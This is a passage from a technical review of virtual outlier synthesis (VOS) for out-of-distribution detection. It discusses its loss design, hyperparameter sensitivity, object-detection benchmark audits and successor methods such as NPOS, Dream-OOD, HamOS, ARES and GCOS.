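| Fixed weights | 51.59 | 88.64 | 48.9 | 49.25 | 85.35 | 30.9 |
| Extra class | 65.25 | 85.26 | 47.0 | 52.98 | 85.91 | 30.1 |

The VOS loss had the best score on every detection measure, but some of the gaps are small. Over three runs, the standard deviation of its AUROC was 1.2 points on PASCAL VOC and 2.1 on BDD-100k, in both cases more than its lead over fixed weights. The clearest differences are in FPR95, where the hinge loss was ten points worse on BDD-100k and the extra class was 18 points worse on PASCAL VOC. The logistic loss may not be the best choice for every kind of outlier. With the more distant outliers used by Jung and colleagues, a loss that compares the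 two energy distributions directly, without $\phi$, did slightly better than a logistic one, with an FPR95 of 6.12% against 6.72% on one test set.

### From energy to a detection score

After training, the same small network turns the energy of a new input into a probability that the input is ID:

$$p(\text{ID} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\phi(E(x))}}$$

If $\phi$ always rises with energy, this score ranks inputs exactly as the plain energy score does, so it has the same AUROC and FPR95. In that case, using the probability makes the score easier to interpret but doesn't improve detection.

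The ranking can change if $\phi$ rises and then falls. Suppose $\phi$ is −2 at an energy of −6, 1 at −4 and −1 at −1. The probabilities of being ID are then 88%, 27% and 73%. The energy score would flag the input with the highest energy first, but $\phi$ gives that input a higher probability of being ID than the middle one. Du and colleagues built $\phi$ for their detectors from two layers with 512 hidden ReLU units, which can rise and fall in this way. This would be most likely at energies that neither the training images nor the virtual outliers reach, where the loss does not constrain $\phi$. Very unfamiliar inputs could have such energies.

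pytorch-ood suggests a single linear layer for $\phi$, which rules out bends. The ranking then matches the energy ranking exactly, provided that the learned slope has the expected sign.

The VOS paper specifies the probability from $\phi$ as the test-time score, but in the instructions Du, Wang and colleagues provide with their code, the evaluation command for CIFAR classifiers selects the energy score. Karzanov and Detyniecki also describe plain energy as the VOS evaluation protocol. When a classifier uses energy at test time, $\phi$ affects detection only through its influence on training.

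### Why the outliers arrive late

Du and colleagues add the virtual outlier loss two thirds of the way through detector training, at iteration 12,000 of 18,000 for PASCAL VOC. Early in training, the features of different classes still overlap, so a Gaussian fitted to one class also covers parts of the others. Its unlikely samples would be poor examples of unfamiliar inputs.

In tests with eight starting points, AUROC rose from 78.55% for a start at iteration 2,000 to 83.41% at 12,000. Later starts gave 81.37% at 14,000 and 82.70% at 16,000, probably because they left less time for training with the loss. FPR95 was best with a start at 10,000, at 49.55% compared with 54.69% at 12,000. These results support a late start, but not the two-thirds point in particular.

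The detector's learning rate also falls tenfold at iteration 12,000, according to the supplement to *FEVER-OOD* (2025), which follows the original training recipe. The features then change more slowly, so the queued vectors stay accurate for longer. Part of the benefit of starting at that iteration may come from the lower learning rate.

For CIFAR classifiers, the outliers are introduced earlier than two thirds of the way through training. The same supplement lists 100 epochs with outliers from epoch 40, and the original code also introduces them at epoch 40.

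VOS makes outliers in the last layer before the logits because deeper layers separate the classes better. Outliers made one layer earlier worked less well, raising FPR95 from 47.53% to 50.24% on PASCAL VOC and from 44.27% to 49.66% on BDD-100k.

### Four settings and their sensitivity

Du and colleagues call their uncertainty loss "completely hyperparameter-free", and Du repeats this in his dissertation. The description is fair compared with the squared hinge loss, which requires someone to choose two energy margins. The logistic uncertainty loss learns its dividing line instead, although Jung and colleagues object that this adds parameters to train.

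A developer using VOS has to choose the number of outliers $t$ kept per class, the queue size, the weight $\beta$ and the starting point. Du and colleagues varied each of these settings in turn for a Faster R-CNN detector trained on PASCAL VOC. The standard configuration had an AUROC of 83.41% in these tests.

| Setting | Standard value | Range tried | Lowest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers kept per class, $t$ | 1 | 1 to 10 | 74.33% at 10 |
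| Queue size | 1,000 | 50 to 1,000 | 77.04% at 50 |
| Loss weight, $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.5 | 57.46% at 0.5 |
| Starting iteration | 12,000 | 2,000 to 16,000 | 78.55% at 2,000 |

The loss weight $\beta$ can hurt performance the most. At $\beta = 0.5$, the detector accepted 99.33% of OOD inputs at the standard threshold, and its mAP on known objects fell from 48.7 to 36.4. Setting the weight too low is much less harmful, as AUROC was still 82.64% at $\beta = 0.01$. But raising it only slightly above the standard value lowers performance, with AUROC already down to 77.47% at $\beta = 0.15$.

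The effect of $t$ is surprisingly large given how little it changes the distances. With 1,024 features, the farthest of 10,000 draws lies at about 34.7 standardised units and the tenth farthest at about 34.2. However, raising $t$ from 1 to 10 also adds nine outliers per class, so the test changes both their number and their distance. FPR95 moved erratically, from 69.72% at $t=4$ to 60.12% at $t=8$ and 76.25% at $t=10$, which suggests considerable variation between training runs. AUROC fell more steadily, which supports keeping only the most extreme draw.

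Larger queues generally helped, as expected if they improve the estimate of the Gaussian. With 50 vectors for each of 20 classes, the shared covariance is estimated from 1,000 vectors, too few to cover all 1,024 directions. The improvement with queue size was not steady, however, with AUROC at 80.20% for 200 vectors per class, 77.68% for 400 and 81.99% for 600.

All four tests used PASCAL VOC images with added speckle noise as the OOD data, so the settings were chosen without using the real OOD test sets. Wei and colleagues also avoided using their test sets for tuning, by choosing LogitNorm's temperature on Gaussian noise. But the VOS tests measure how well the detector flags noisy pictures of known objects, such as dogs, and the settings that do this best may not be the best for clean pictures of unknown objects.

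## What VOS gained in object detection and image classification

Du and colleagues built VOS mainly for object detectors, because one photograph can contain both familiar and unfamiliar things. If a moose stands between two parked cars, labelling the whole picture familiar or unfamiliar will be wrong about either the moose or the cars. A detector draws a box around each object and labels each box separately, so it can reject the moose and still report the cars. VOS clearly improved the recognition of unfamiliar inputs in object detection, but helped much less in ordinary image classification. Later audits found errors in the object-detection benchmark and a large gap in what its metrics measured.

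### The object-detection tests

The main tests use Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, the part of the detector that turns an image into features. One detector was trained on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC with 16,551 images, and another on the ten classes of BDD-100k with 69,853 driving images. Du and colleagues took images of unfamiliar objects from MS-COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of everyday photographs, and checked by hand that none showed a known class. They tested the PASCAL VOC detector on 930 COCO images, the BDD-100k detector on 1,880 COCO images, and both on 1,761 OpenImages images.

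The detector runs on ordinary test images and on the OOD images, and keeps every box above a confidence threshold. All boxes on the ordinary images count as ID and all boxes on the OOD images count as OOD, whatever they contain. AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a score separates the two groups. Because the OOD images are supposed to contain no known classes, the benchmark never includes the case that motivated it, where an unknown object such as a moose appears in the same image as known objects such as cars.

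The table compares VOS with three alternatives on the ResNet-50 detectors. CSI is a training method that contrasts images with rotated copies of themselves. Each cell gives FPR95 and then AUROC, both in percent. The VOS figures are averages over three runs.

| Known classes | OOD images | Energy | CSI | GODIN | VOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | COCO | 56.89 / 83.69 | 59.91 / 81.83 | 59.57 / 83.12 | 47.53 / 88.70 |
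| PASCAL VOC | OpenImages | 58.69 / 82.98 | 57.41 / 82.95 | 70.28 / 79.23 | 51.33 / 85.23 |
| BDD-100k | COCO | 60.06 / 77.48 | 47.10 / 84.09 | 57.27 / 85.22 | 44.27 / 86.87 |
| BDD-100k | OpenImages | 54.97 / 79.60 | 37.06 / 87.99 | 50.17 / 87.18 | 35.54 / 88.52 |

VOS had the best result in every row, and the detectors remained as good at their main task. On PASCAL VOC, mean average precision was 48.9 with VOS and 48.7 without it. On BDD-100k, it was 31.3 with VOS and 31.2 without it.

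The size of VOS's gain depends on the method it is compared with. With COCO as the OOD set, VOS raised AUROC over energy by 5.0 points on PASCAL VOC and by 9.4 on BDD-100k. But energy is a weak baseline on BDD-100k, where GODIN and CSI both did far better. VOS beat the better of the two by only 1.7 points of AUROC on COCO and 0.5 on OpenImages, less than VOS's standard deviations of 2.1 and 1.3. The paper's headline result, a reduction in FPR95 of up to 9.36 points against the previous best method, comes from PASCAL VOC with COCO as the OOD set.

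Du and colleagues also trained detectors with VOS on a different backbone, RegNetX. For detectors trained on BDD-100k, AUROC rose to 89.08% with COCO as the unfamiliar data and 92.13% with OpenImages. They didn't report a RegNetX detector without VOS, so we can't tell how much of this gain comes from the virtual outliers. The backbone clearly contributed something, since mean average precision on PASCAL VOC rose to 51.6, and VOS had hardly changed that figure on ResNet-50.

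### A smaller gain on CIFAR-10

For image classification, Du and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and averaged results over the same six OOD test sets as the LogitNorm paper, none of them near-OOD. On a Wide ResNet, VOS raised AUROC from 91.88% with energy alone to 94.06% and lowered FPR95 from 33.01% to 24.87%. On a DenseNet, it raised AUROC from 94.51% to 95.33% and lowered FPR95 from 27.44% to 22.47%. The Wide ResNet's classification accuracy fell from 94.84% to 94.68%.

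The AUROC gains of 2.2 and 0.8 points are much smaller than those for object detection with COCO, partly because energy's AUROC was already closer to 100%. VOS removed 27% of the remaining gap to 100% on the Wide ResNet and 15% on the DenseNet, compared with 31% on PASCAL VOC and 42% on BDD-100k in object detection with COCO.

Here too, VOS had a stronger rival than energy. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 93.27% on the Wide ResNet, within a point of VOS. The rivals' results also depend heavily on who trains the network. Du and colleagues measured an AUROC of 92.44% for GODIN on the Wide ResNet, while Wei and colleagues got 95.07% with the same kind of network and test sets. That difference is larger than VOS's lead over any of the stronger rivals, so the CIFAR-10 table is better evidence that VOS improves on energy than it is for a ranking of the methods.

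### Where the gain comes from

VOS adds both virtual outliers and a loss that uses them. To separate their effects, Du and colleagues replaced the virtual outliers with other kinds of outliers in the PASCAL VOC detector and tested each version on COCO. The first row of the table shows the ordinary detector with the energy score.

| Outliers during training | AUROC | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
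| None | 83.69% | 48.7 |
| Blends of two known objects | 61.23% to 63.99% | 44.3 to 46.9 |
| Features of known objects plus noise | 66.67% to 68.02% | 48.6 to 48.7 |
| Background regions | 63.45% to 77.26% | 48.1 to 48.5 |
| Images from a GAN | 83.67% | 48.5 |
| Gaussian noise as features | 85.98% | 48.5 |
| VOS | 88.70% | 48.9 |

Most of these substitutes were worse than no outliers at all. The background regions are candidate boxes that Faster R-CNN proposes and then classifies as containing no known object. Du and colleagues say these regions failed because they closely resemble the known objects in feature space. The results are consistent with this, since random background regions gave 66.03%, while the regions that the detector was most certain were background gave 77.26%. Training on outliers that overlap the known classes probably makes a detector less certain about objects it should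 recognise.

Using Gaussian noise as the outliers, by contrast, achieved 2.3 of the 5.0 AUROC points that VOS gained over the energy score. Nearly half the improvement thus required only features that the network could learn to separate from real ones, without a model of the classes. The other 2.7 points are the evidence that placing outliers around each class helps. This split is rough, because AUROC varied by 1.2 points between VOS runs and no spread was published for the noise result.

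The GAN comparison is less informative about placement because the GAN baseline differs from VOS in its loss as well as its outliers. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, learns to produce images by competing with a second network trained to identify the fakes. The baseline pushed the detector's predictions on the generated images towards equal probabilities. The same approach was also unreliable on CIFAR-10, where its AUROC was 89.60% with the Wide ResNet and 54.14%, near chance, with the DenseNet.

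The loss matters too, so good outliers alone didn't guarantee a better detector at the usual threshold. When Du and colleagues treated the virtual outliers as an extra class, AUROC was 1.6 points better than with energy and no outliers, but FPR95 was more than eight points worse.

Real outliers did slightly better than virtual ones. Du and colleagues trained a PASCAL VOC detector by outlier exposure, using OpenImages pictures with any overlap with the known classes removed, and it reached an AUROC of 90.18% on COCO. VOS closed about three quarters of the gap between the energy score and that result without any extra images. The test suits outlier exposure because the training outliers and the COCO test images are both everyday photographs. The advantage might be smaller for a developer whose collected outliers look less like the unfamiliar inputs that appear in use.

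### Known objects in the OOD images

The benchmark's scoring rule works only if the OOD images contain no known objects. If one contains a car, a detector that confidently reports the car is right, but the benchmark counts the detection as an error. Two groups checked the images in 2025 and found many that contained known objects.

In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) checked the OpenImages test set with a separate detector that recognises more than 500 categories. It found known objects in 104 of the 1,852 images, or under 6%. These objects made up 12.75% of all detections for the PASCAL VOC task and 13.77% for BDD-100k, because detectors are good at finding what they were trained to find. Wu and colleagues estimate that the images containing known objects inflated FPR95 by 9.85 points for PASCAL VOC and 5.58 points for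 BDD-100k.

These errors make every method look worse than it is, but they may not change the ranking. If 12.75% of the boxes on OOD images show known objects and every method accepts 95% of them, excluding those boxes would lower VOS's FPR95 on PASCAL VOC with OpenImages from 51% to about 45%, and energy's from 59% to about 53%. VOS's lead would grow by about a percentage point.

In *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues manually inspected the OOD images and found 106 with people or parts of people and 142 with dining tables, which are a PASCAL VOC class. An automatic search can easily miss the tables because the datasets label the spoons, plates and food on them but not the tables themselves. The problem is smaller for BDD-100k, which has no class for tables, and the researchers removed only 73 of its 3,641 OOD images.

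Wu and colleagues also found the opposite error. The ordinary test images contain unlabelled unfamiliar objects, including camels and penguins. They estimate that such objects appear in 8.7% of the PASCAL VOC test images and 16.5% of those in BDD-100k. If a detector puts a box around a camel and the score correctly rejects it, the benchmark counts a false alarm. FPR95 allows the threshold to reject only 5% of the boxes on ordinary images. The unlabelled objects make up 5.6% of all the objects counted in PASCAL VOC and 4.2% in BDD-100k, so they could use up most of that allowance if the detector drew boxes around them. A stricter threshold would catch more unfamiliar objects elsewhere, but it would then appear to reject too many familiar ones.

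### VOS on the cleaned images

Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images, added new ones and sorted the PASCAL VOC test sets into near and far groups. Zebras, for example, are near because they resemble horses. The team then re-tested the detectors that Du and colleagues had released. The table gives AUROC and then FPR95, in percent, for both detectors using the energy score.

| Known classes | OOD images | Ordinary detector | VOS detector |
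|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | COCO, near | 86.5 / 45.5 | 90.0 / 44.6 |
| PASCAL VOC | COCO, far | 82.3 / 56.2 | 89.1 / 44.9 |
| PASCAL VOC | OpenImages, near | 81.5 / 57.9 | 84.4 / 60.0 |
| PASCAL VOC | OpenImages, far | 81.8 / 52.6 | 86.0 / 49.1 |
| BDD-100k | COCO | 72.4 / 64.4 | 84.8 / 49.1 |
| BDD-100k | OpenImages | 73.3 / 60.3 | 88.1 / 38.5 |

VOS kept its AUROC advantage in all six rows. On PASCAL VOC the advantage averages 4.4 points, slightly more than the 3.6 in the original tests. The average advantage in FPR95 shrank from 8.4 points to 3.4, and on near objects from OpenImages VOS had a worse FPR95 than the ordinary detector. The images changed in several ways at once, so the hidden people and tables may not be the cause.

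How well VOS compares on the driving data also depends on which methods it is compared with. On the ordinary BDD-100k detector, the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 89.5% on COCO and 89.0% on OpenImages, above VOS on both. LaRD, a score computed from the activations of an intermediate layer, reached 96.6% and 97.7%, with an FPR95 of 15.8% and 8.6%. The LaRD figures are the best of three variants, which inflates them slightly, but not enough to explain its lead over VOS. LaRD also doesn't require retraining the detector.

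On PASCAL VOC the order reverses, with LaRD's AUROC on the ordinary detector between 68.6% and 73.8%, well below that of VOS. A likely reason is that the road scenes in BDD-100k look very different from the everyday photographs in COCO and OpenImages. Montoya and colleagues confirmed with a separate image model that BDD-100k is less similar to its OOD images than PASCAL VOC is. A score based on intermediate features may therefore depend on the kind of picture as much as on the object in the box. A test with unfamiliar objects in ordinary road scenes would show how much the score depends on the object itself, and would also be closer to what a car encounters.

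### Objects that the detector never finds

Cleaning the images does not fix a more basic problem, which is that AUROC and FPR95 cover only the objects that receive a box. If the detector misses the moose entirely, no score is computed and neither measure gets worse. Montoya and colleagues found that the ordinary BDD-100k detector drew no boxes on 59% of the original OpenImages test images, compared with 54% for the detector trained with VOS.

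Du and colleagues had discussed this limitation in an appendix to the VOS paper, and Du kept the discussion in his dissertation. They aim for every box the detector reports to contain a known object, and do not claim to find every unknown one. They add that the VOS detector for BDD-100k drew 25% more boxes on OOD data than the ordinary detector and rejected 63% more.

The extra boxes complicate the FPR95 comparison. If the ordinary detector draws 100 boxes on COCO images, the energy score accepts about 60 of them as known objects, at an FPR95 of 60.06%. If the 25% increase in boxes applies to these images, VOS draws 125 and accepts about 55, at an FPR95 of 44.27%. FPR95 falls by more than a quarter, but the number of boxes wrongly accepted as known objects falls by only 8%.

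Montoya and colleagues measured this more directly by comparing the boxes with the labelled unknown objects in each image. A box matches an object if their overlap is at least half the area they cover together. The next table gives the share of all labelled unknown objects that each detector flagged as unknown and the share it reported as a known class. Both detectors again use the energy score.

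| Known classes | OOD images | Ordinary detector | VOS detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | COCO, near | 24.8% / 16.0% | 24.6% / 20.5% |
| PASCAL VOC | COCO, far | 9.9% / 9.8% | 11.3% / 9.6% |
| PASCAL VOC | OpenImages, near | 15.2% / 18.1% | 12.8% / 22.3% |
| PASCAL VOC | OpenImages, far | 6.6% / 5.8% | 7.1% / 6.3% |
| BDD-100k | COCO | 3.0% / 2.0% | 4.7% / 1.8% |
| BDD-100k | OpenImages | 3.4% / 0.6% | 5.6% / 0.6% |

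VOS mistook near objects for known classes more often, which is the more dangerous error. On COCO, it reported 20.5% of them as known classes, compared with 16.0% for the ordinary detector, while both detectors flagged about the same share as unknown. VOS's AUROC on the same images was still 3.5 points higher. Both results can hold because the VOS detector found more of the near objects and gave most of the additional ones a known label.

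On the driving detector, VOS flagged more objects without mislabelling more, but it still flagged only about one unknown object in 20 and overlooked more than 90% of them. Only about a quarter of the boxes it flagged matched a labelled unknown object, although some of the others may contain objects that nobody labelled. A better score barely helps with the overlooked objects. LaRD on the ordinary detector had an AUROC of 96.6% but flagged just 4.2% of the unknown objects in COCO. Combining LaRD with the VOS detector raised this to 6.0%, so VOS's extra boxes have some value.

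The two audits differ on whether those boxes are desirable. Montoya and colleagues treat an overlooked object as a failure that can be as hazardous as a wrong label. Wu and colleagues count every prediction on an unfamiliar object as a hallucination and regard zero as ideal. They fine-tuned YOLOv10, a fast one-stage detector, to treat things that resemble the known classes as background, using about 2,000 real images of such things. Its predictions on their near-OOD set fell from 701 to 133 for the BDD-100k task, while its mean average precision dropped by about one point. By the standard of *FindMeIfYouCan*, many of the 568 missing predictions could be overlooked objects. Ignoring a moose is harmless for a system that only counts cars, but a vehicle that relies on the detector to avoid collisions needs it to report that something is there.

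## Later ways of making outliers

If a class's features aren't Gaussian, the outliers VOS samples for it can land among real features. Karzanov and Detyniecki plotted the features of a trained network and found that some class clusters were round and others elongated. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add that Gaussian draws vary too little to represent the range of real unknown inputs. Later methods change where the outliers come from, but most also change the loss, the detection score or the training images, so their full gain over VOS can't be credited to better outliers.

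### NPOS: sampling around the outermost features

In *Non-parametric Outlier Synthesis*, Tao, Du and colleagues replace the class Gaussian with distances between neighbouring features. Their method, NPOS, works in four steps:

1. Scale the stored feature vectors to length 1 and measure each one's distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, $d_k(z) = \|z - z_{(k)}\|$.
2. In each class, select the vectors with the largest distances as boundary points.
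3. Draw several candidates around each boundary point from a round Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction.
4. Keep the candidate with the largest $k$-th neighbour distance.

NPOS uses the Gaussian only to add noise around individual points, so the outliers can follow a cluster of any shape. The boundary is loose, though. With the CIFAR settings, NPOS treats 200 of the 600 vectors it stores for each class as boundary points.

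NPOS also changes both parts of the loss. The small network $\phi$ receives the whole feature vector instead of its energy. In the classification loss, each class's logit is the cosine between the image's features and a typical vector for that class, and NPOS divides the logits by $\tau\|f\|$, as LogitNorm does. At test time, NPOS applies softmax to the cosines without dividing by their norm.

The main tests fine-tune CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and their captions, on 100 ImageNet classes (ImageNet-100). The OOD images show plants, scenes and textures. VOS reached an average AUROC of 95.69% and NPOS 98.74%. Tao and colleagues also trained VOS with the new classification loss and NPOS with ordinary cross-entropy:

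| Classification loss | Gaussian outliers | NPOS outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.69% | 95.75% |
| Normalised cosine loss | 96.77% | 98.74% |

NPOS was no better than VOS with cross-entropy, but its outliers added two points with the cosine loss, probably because that loss produces compact clusters with clearer edges. In the same matched comparison on the full ImageNet, AUROC barely changed (91.19% and 91.22%), but FPR95 fell from 41.32% to 37.93%.

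Without pre-training, NPOS had a higher AUROC than VOS on CIFAR-10 (95.22% against 94.10%), CIFAR-100 (89.12% against 78.95%) and ImageNet-100 (93.93% against 88.65%). However, the two methods used different classification losses, and NPOS trained for 500 epochs, whereas the networks for the post-hoc baselines trained for 100.

The sampling takes little time. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-100 took 30.8 minutes with NPOS and 30.0 with VOS. NPOS also did not make the classifier noticeably worse on altered images of known classes, which outlier exposure can do. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 72.6% with NPOS, compared with 73.0% with cross-entropy.

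### Dream-OOD: turning outliers into pictures

*Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses the NPOS sampling rule to make images. Its method, Dream-OOD, relies on Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step. A text prompt, converted into vectors, guides the process. A prompt can easily name a known class, but nobody can write prompts for everything a classifier might not know.

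Dream-OOD generates outlier images without needing words to describe them. It first trains an image encoder so that the features of each image point in the same direction as Stable Diffusion's vector for the class name. The features of jellyfish pictures then cluster around the vector for "jellyfish", and NPOS sampling produces a new vector $v$ at the edge of that cluster. Dream-OOD rescales $v$ to the length of the original word vector and substitutes it for the class name in the prompt "A high-quality photo of a jellyfish". Stable Diffusion generates an image from this altered prompt, and the image looks less like a jellyfish as the sampling variance grows.

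A new classifier then trains on the real images and 100,000 generated outlier images, using the VOS uncertainty loss. Developers can inspect the generated images, which is impossible with feature vectors. These images also pass through the whole network, so the outlier loss can adjust every layer.

Du, Sun and colleagues trained ResNet-34 classifiers and compared several ways of choosing the vector that guides the generator, using the same number of pictures for each. The table gives average AUROC.

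| Outliers | ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| VOS features | 90.03% | 79.48% |
| NPOS features | 89.04% | 85.90% |
| Pictures from names of other classes | 87.84% | 85.87% |
| Pictures from class names plus Gaussian noise | 89.91% | 88.83% |
| Pictures from class names plus learned noise | 91.45% | 87.72% |
| Pictures from halfway between two class names | 90.82% | 87.09% |
| Dream-OOD | 92.02% | 90.15% |

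On CIFAR-100, every kind of generated picture beat VOS by more than six points. Most of Dream-OOD's 10.7-point gain therefore came from training on generated pictures, and its sampling rule added only 1.3 points over simple noise. Compared with VOS, Dream-OOD raised AUROC from 82.66% to 99.73% on iSUN but only from 75.85% to 79.94% on Places365. On ImageNet-100, it beat VOS by two points, and softmax confidence without outliers already reached 90.01%.

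Dream-OOD needs no collection of outliers, but it still relies on outside data, because Stable Diffusion was trained on five billion captioned images. In a direct comparison on CIFAR-100, using 300,000 real outlier images gave an AUROC of 91.34%, slightly better than Dream-OOD's, but an FPR95 of 54.32%, much worse than Dream-OOD's 40.31%.

Most of the extra computing time goes into generating the pictures. If each takes two seconds, one graphics processor needs about 56 hours to generate 100,000 of them before the classifier starts training. Developers can reuse the pictures in later runs, but they need new ones if the set of known classes changes.

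Later methods change how the guiding vector is chosen. NCIS (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024) replaces the sampling around boundary points with a network that learns the curved shape of each class in the diffusion model's embedding space. BOOD (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) alters the features of a known image until they cross the classifier's decision boundary, then uses a diffusion model to generate an image from them.

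### HamOS: walking away from the midpoints

Li and Zhang return to feature space but look for outliers between classes. Their method, HamOS, finds them with a Markov chain, a sequence in which each new point depends on the one before. An added set of layers, the projection head, maps features to vectors of length 1, so all points lie on a sphere.

1. For each class and its nearest neighbouring classes, start at the midpoint between the two class centres.
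2. Give the point a random push and simulate its motion along the sphere, with a force that pulls it away from both classes.
3. Accept or reject the new position by a standard probability rule, and reject it outright if it is much deeper inside a known class than the midpoint was.
4. Repeat from the current position, collecting the points visited along the way as outliers.

The force comes from a measure of how far a point $z$ lies from classes $u$ and $v$:

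$$P(z) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\|z - z_{u(k)}\| + \|z - z_{v(k)}\|\right)$$

Here $z_{u(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest feature of class $u$. The algorithm, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, treats $-\log P(z)$ as the height of a landscape, so the moving point tends to roll towards larger distances, but the slope is gentle. Li and Zhang found an average angle of about 86° between class centres. If we ignore the spread within classes, the midpoint of two such centres is 0.74 from each, and a point at right angles to both is 1.41 away. The target density is therefore only about twice as high at the second point as at the first, so the random pushes probably account for much of the movement.

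The loss for the outliers is meant to stop them from matching any class, but the printed formula does the opposite, because it minimises the average log-probability over the classes. For two classes, that average is −0.69 for an even split and −2.31 for a split of 99% to 1%, so minimising it favours confident predictions. The sign is probably a mistake, and anyone reimplementing the method from the paper would need to reverse it.

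Li and Zhang fine-tuned pre-trained networks for 20 epochs, using ResNet-34 for CIFAR and ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and tested them mainly on far-OOD images. HamOS uses CIDER's contrastive loss, which pulls examples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, and detects outliers with the KNN score. The CIDER row in the table of average AUROC gives the result of training with that loss but without outliers.

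| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 91.42% | 81.40% | 87.92% |
| CIDER | 95.76% | 81.77% | 84.88% |
| NPOS | 96.61% | 81.02% | 83.45% |
| HamOS | 97.11% | 83.64% | 88.59% |

HamOS beat VOS by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10, but CIDER also beat VOS, by 4.3 points. HamOS's lead over CIDER, between 1.4 and 3.7 points, is a better estimate of what the outliers contribute, though an imperfect one because HamOS also keeps a separate classification layer trained with cross-entropy. NPOS did worse than both CIDER and VOS on the same two of the three datasets, which casts doubt on its advantage outside its original tests.

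Hamiltonian Monte Carlo takes more computation than Gaussian sampling, but Li and Zhang report that training with it takes about as long as training with VOS or NPOS, and less time than NPOS on ImageNet.

### ARES: moving farther out

Jung and colleagues argue that outliers near the known classes don't resemble real unknown inputs closely enough. Their method, ARES, has four stages. The Escape stage blends training images with fractal images and keeps the original training labels. The Expansion stage averages the features of pairs of the altered images, using random weights. The Estimation stage fits a single Gaussian to all the averaged features and keeps the 128 least likely of 10,000 candidates. The Divergence stage then trains the network to separate the energies of the outliers from those of the altered images.

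ARES thus keeps the Gaussian assumption and changes what the Gaussian describes. The Expansion stage also does less than its name suggests. If $a$ and $b$ are independent feature vectors with covariance $\Sigma$ and $\lambda$ is the random weight, then

$$\text{Cov}\left(\lambda a + (1-\lambda)b\right) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2\right]\Sigma = 0.6\,\Sigma$$

for the distribution of weights that ARES uses. Averaging shrinks the overall spread and fills the gaps between classes. Any move away from the original images has to come mainly from the fractals and from selecting unlikely candidates.

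With a Wide ResNet, ARES averaged 98.10% AUROC across five far-OOD test sets on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.44% for VOS. On CIFAR-100, it averaged 91.21%, compared with 80.84% for VOS. But the ARES classifier also trained on fractal-blended images, which are known to improve OOD detection by themselves, and it used a different loss and 500 epochs, compared with 100 for most rival methods. With 100 epochs, its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose from about 8.5% to 13.51%, still far below the 32.27% of VOS.

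Jung and colleagues removed the first three stages one at a time and measured FPR95 on cropped LSUN images. The complete method scored 6.00%, compared with 6.75% without Estimation, 7.05% without Expansion, and 11.25% without Escape, the fractal stage. VOS scored 8.38% on the same test set, so ARES without the fractals was worse than VOS. The differences from removing Estimation or Expansion could be noise, because the complete method's result on this test set varied between 4.80% and 6.12% elsewhere in the paper. The fractals seem to matter most, but the test can't show whether they help by producing better outliers or by giving the classifier more varied training images.

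Jung and colleagues report that each epoch takes modestly more computation. The larger burden is the longer training and the need for a collection of fractal images, though these are easier to obtain than real outliers.

### GCOS: following the flattest directions

Karzanov and Detyniecki's Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis (GCOS, 2026) uses the shape of each class more directly. A class's features vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, where even a short step can lead away from every known example.

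1. For each class, find the main directions of variation that together explain 90% of the variance, and set them aside.
2. Choose a remaining direction $v$ and place an outlier at $\mu_k + \alpha v$, where $\mu_k$ is the class mean.
3. Compute the Mahalanobis scores of held-out images of that class and find the values of $\alpha$ that match their 95th and 99th percentiles.
4. Draw $\alpha$ at random between these two values.

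The percentiles come from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to set thresholds with a guaranteed error rate. The guarantee doesn't hold here because the network keeps changing in response to the outliers. Karzanov and Detyniecki present their use of the method only as a heuristic.

The chi-squared calculation used earlier for VOS puts the two percentiles at 12.5 and 13.0 standardised units for 128 Gaussian features. A VOS outlier is slightly farther out, at 14.0, but its displacement is spread over all 128 directions, at about 1.2 units each. A GCOS outlier is displaced by 12.5 to 13 units in a single direction. If the last layer ignores that direction, the outlier has the same energy as the class mean, so the hidden directions that weaken VOS can also weaken GCOS.

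GCOS also replaces the VOS loss with one that requires a minimum gap between the energies of known examples and outliers. The printed formula omits the minus sign in the energy, so using it as written would push the energies of the two groups in the wrong directions.

Karzanov and Detyniecki focus on near-OOD inputs. Their tests include dog breeds similar to those in the training data, digits in unfamiliar colours, defective industrial parts (MVTec), and retinal images showing diseases absent from the training data. They also combine GCOS outliers with the original VOS loss to isolate the effect of the outliers. The table gives AUROC for a Wide ResNet, averaged over four OOD sets for each CIFAR dataset.

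| Known classes | VOS | GCOS outliers, VOS loss | Full GCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 94.71% | 93.21% | 99.50% |
| Dog breeds | 99.25% | 99.42% | 99.55% |
| Retinal images | 70.52% | 80.05% | 79.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.77% | 88.28% | 90.77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.76% | 80.84% | 78.47% |

On their own, the outliers brought a clear gain only on the retinal images. On MVTec, a network trained without outliers reached 94.86%, compared with 95.61% for full GCOS and 80.37% for VOS. GCOS's lead over VOS was therefore mostly due to VOS lowering the score.

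Some of the main results also depend on the random seed. Over five runs, GCOS averaged 92.90% on the coloured digits and 97.39% on the dogs, below the VOS figures in the table, but 76.60% on the retinal images and 98.71% on MVTec, both well above VOS. The near-OOD advantage didn't extend to the usual CIFAR pair. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar images, VOS reached 87.08% and full GCOS 82.48%. On ImageNet-100 the two were nearly tied, at 94.1% for VOS and 94.3% for GCOS.

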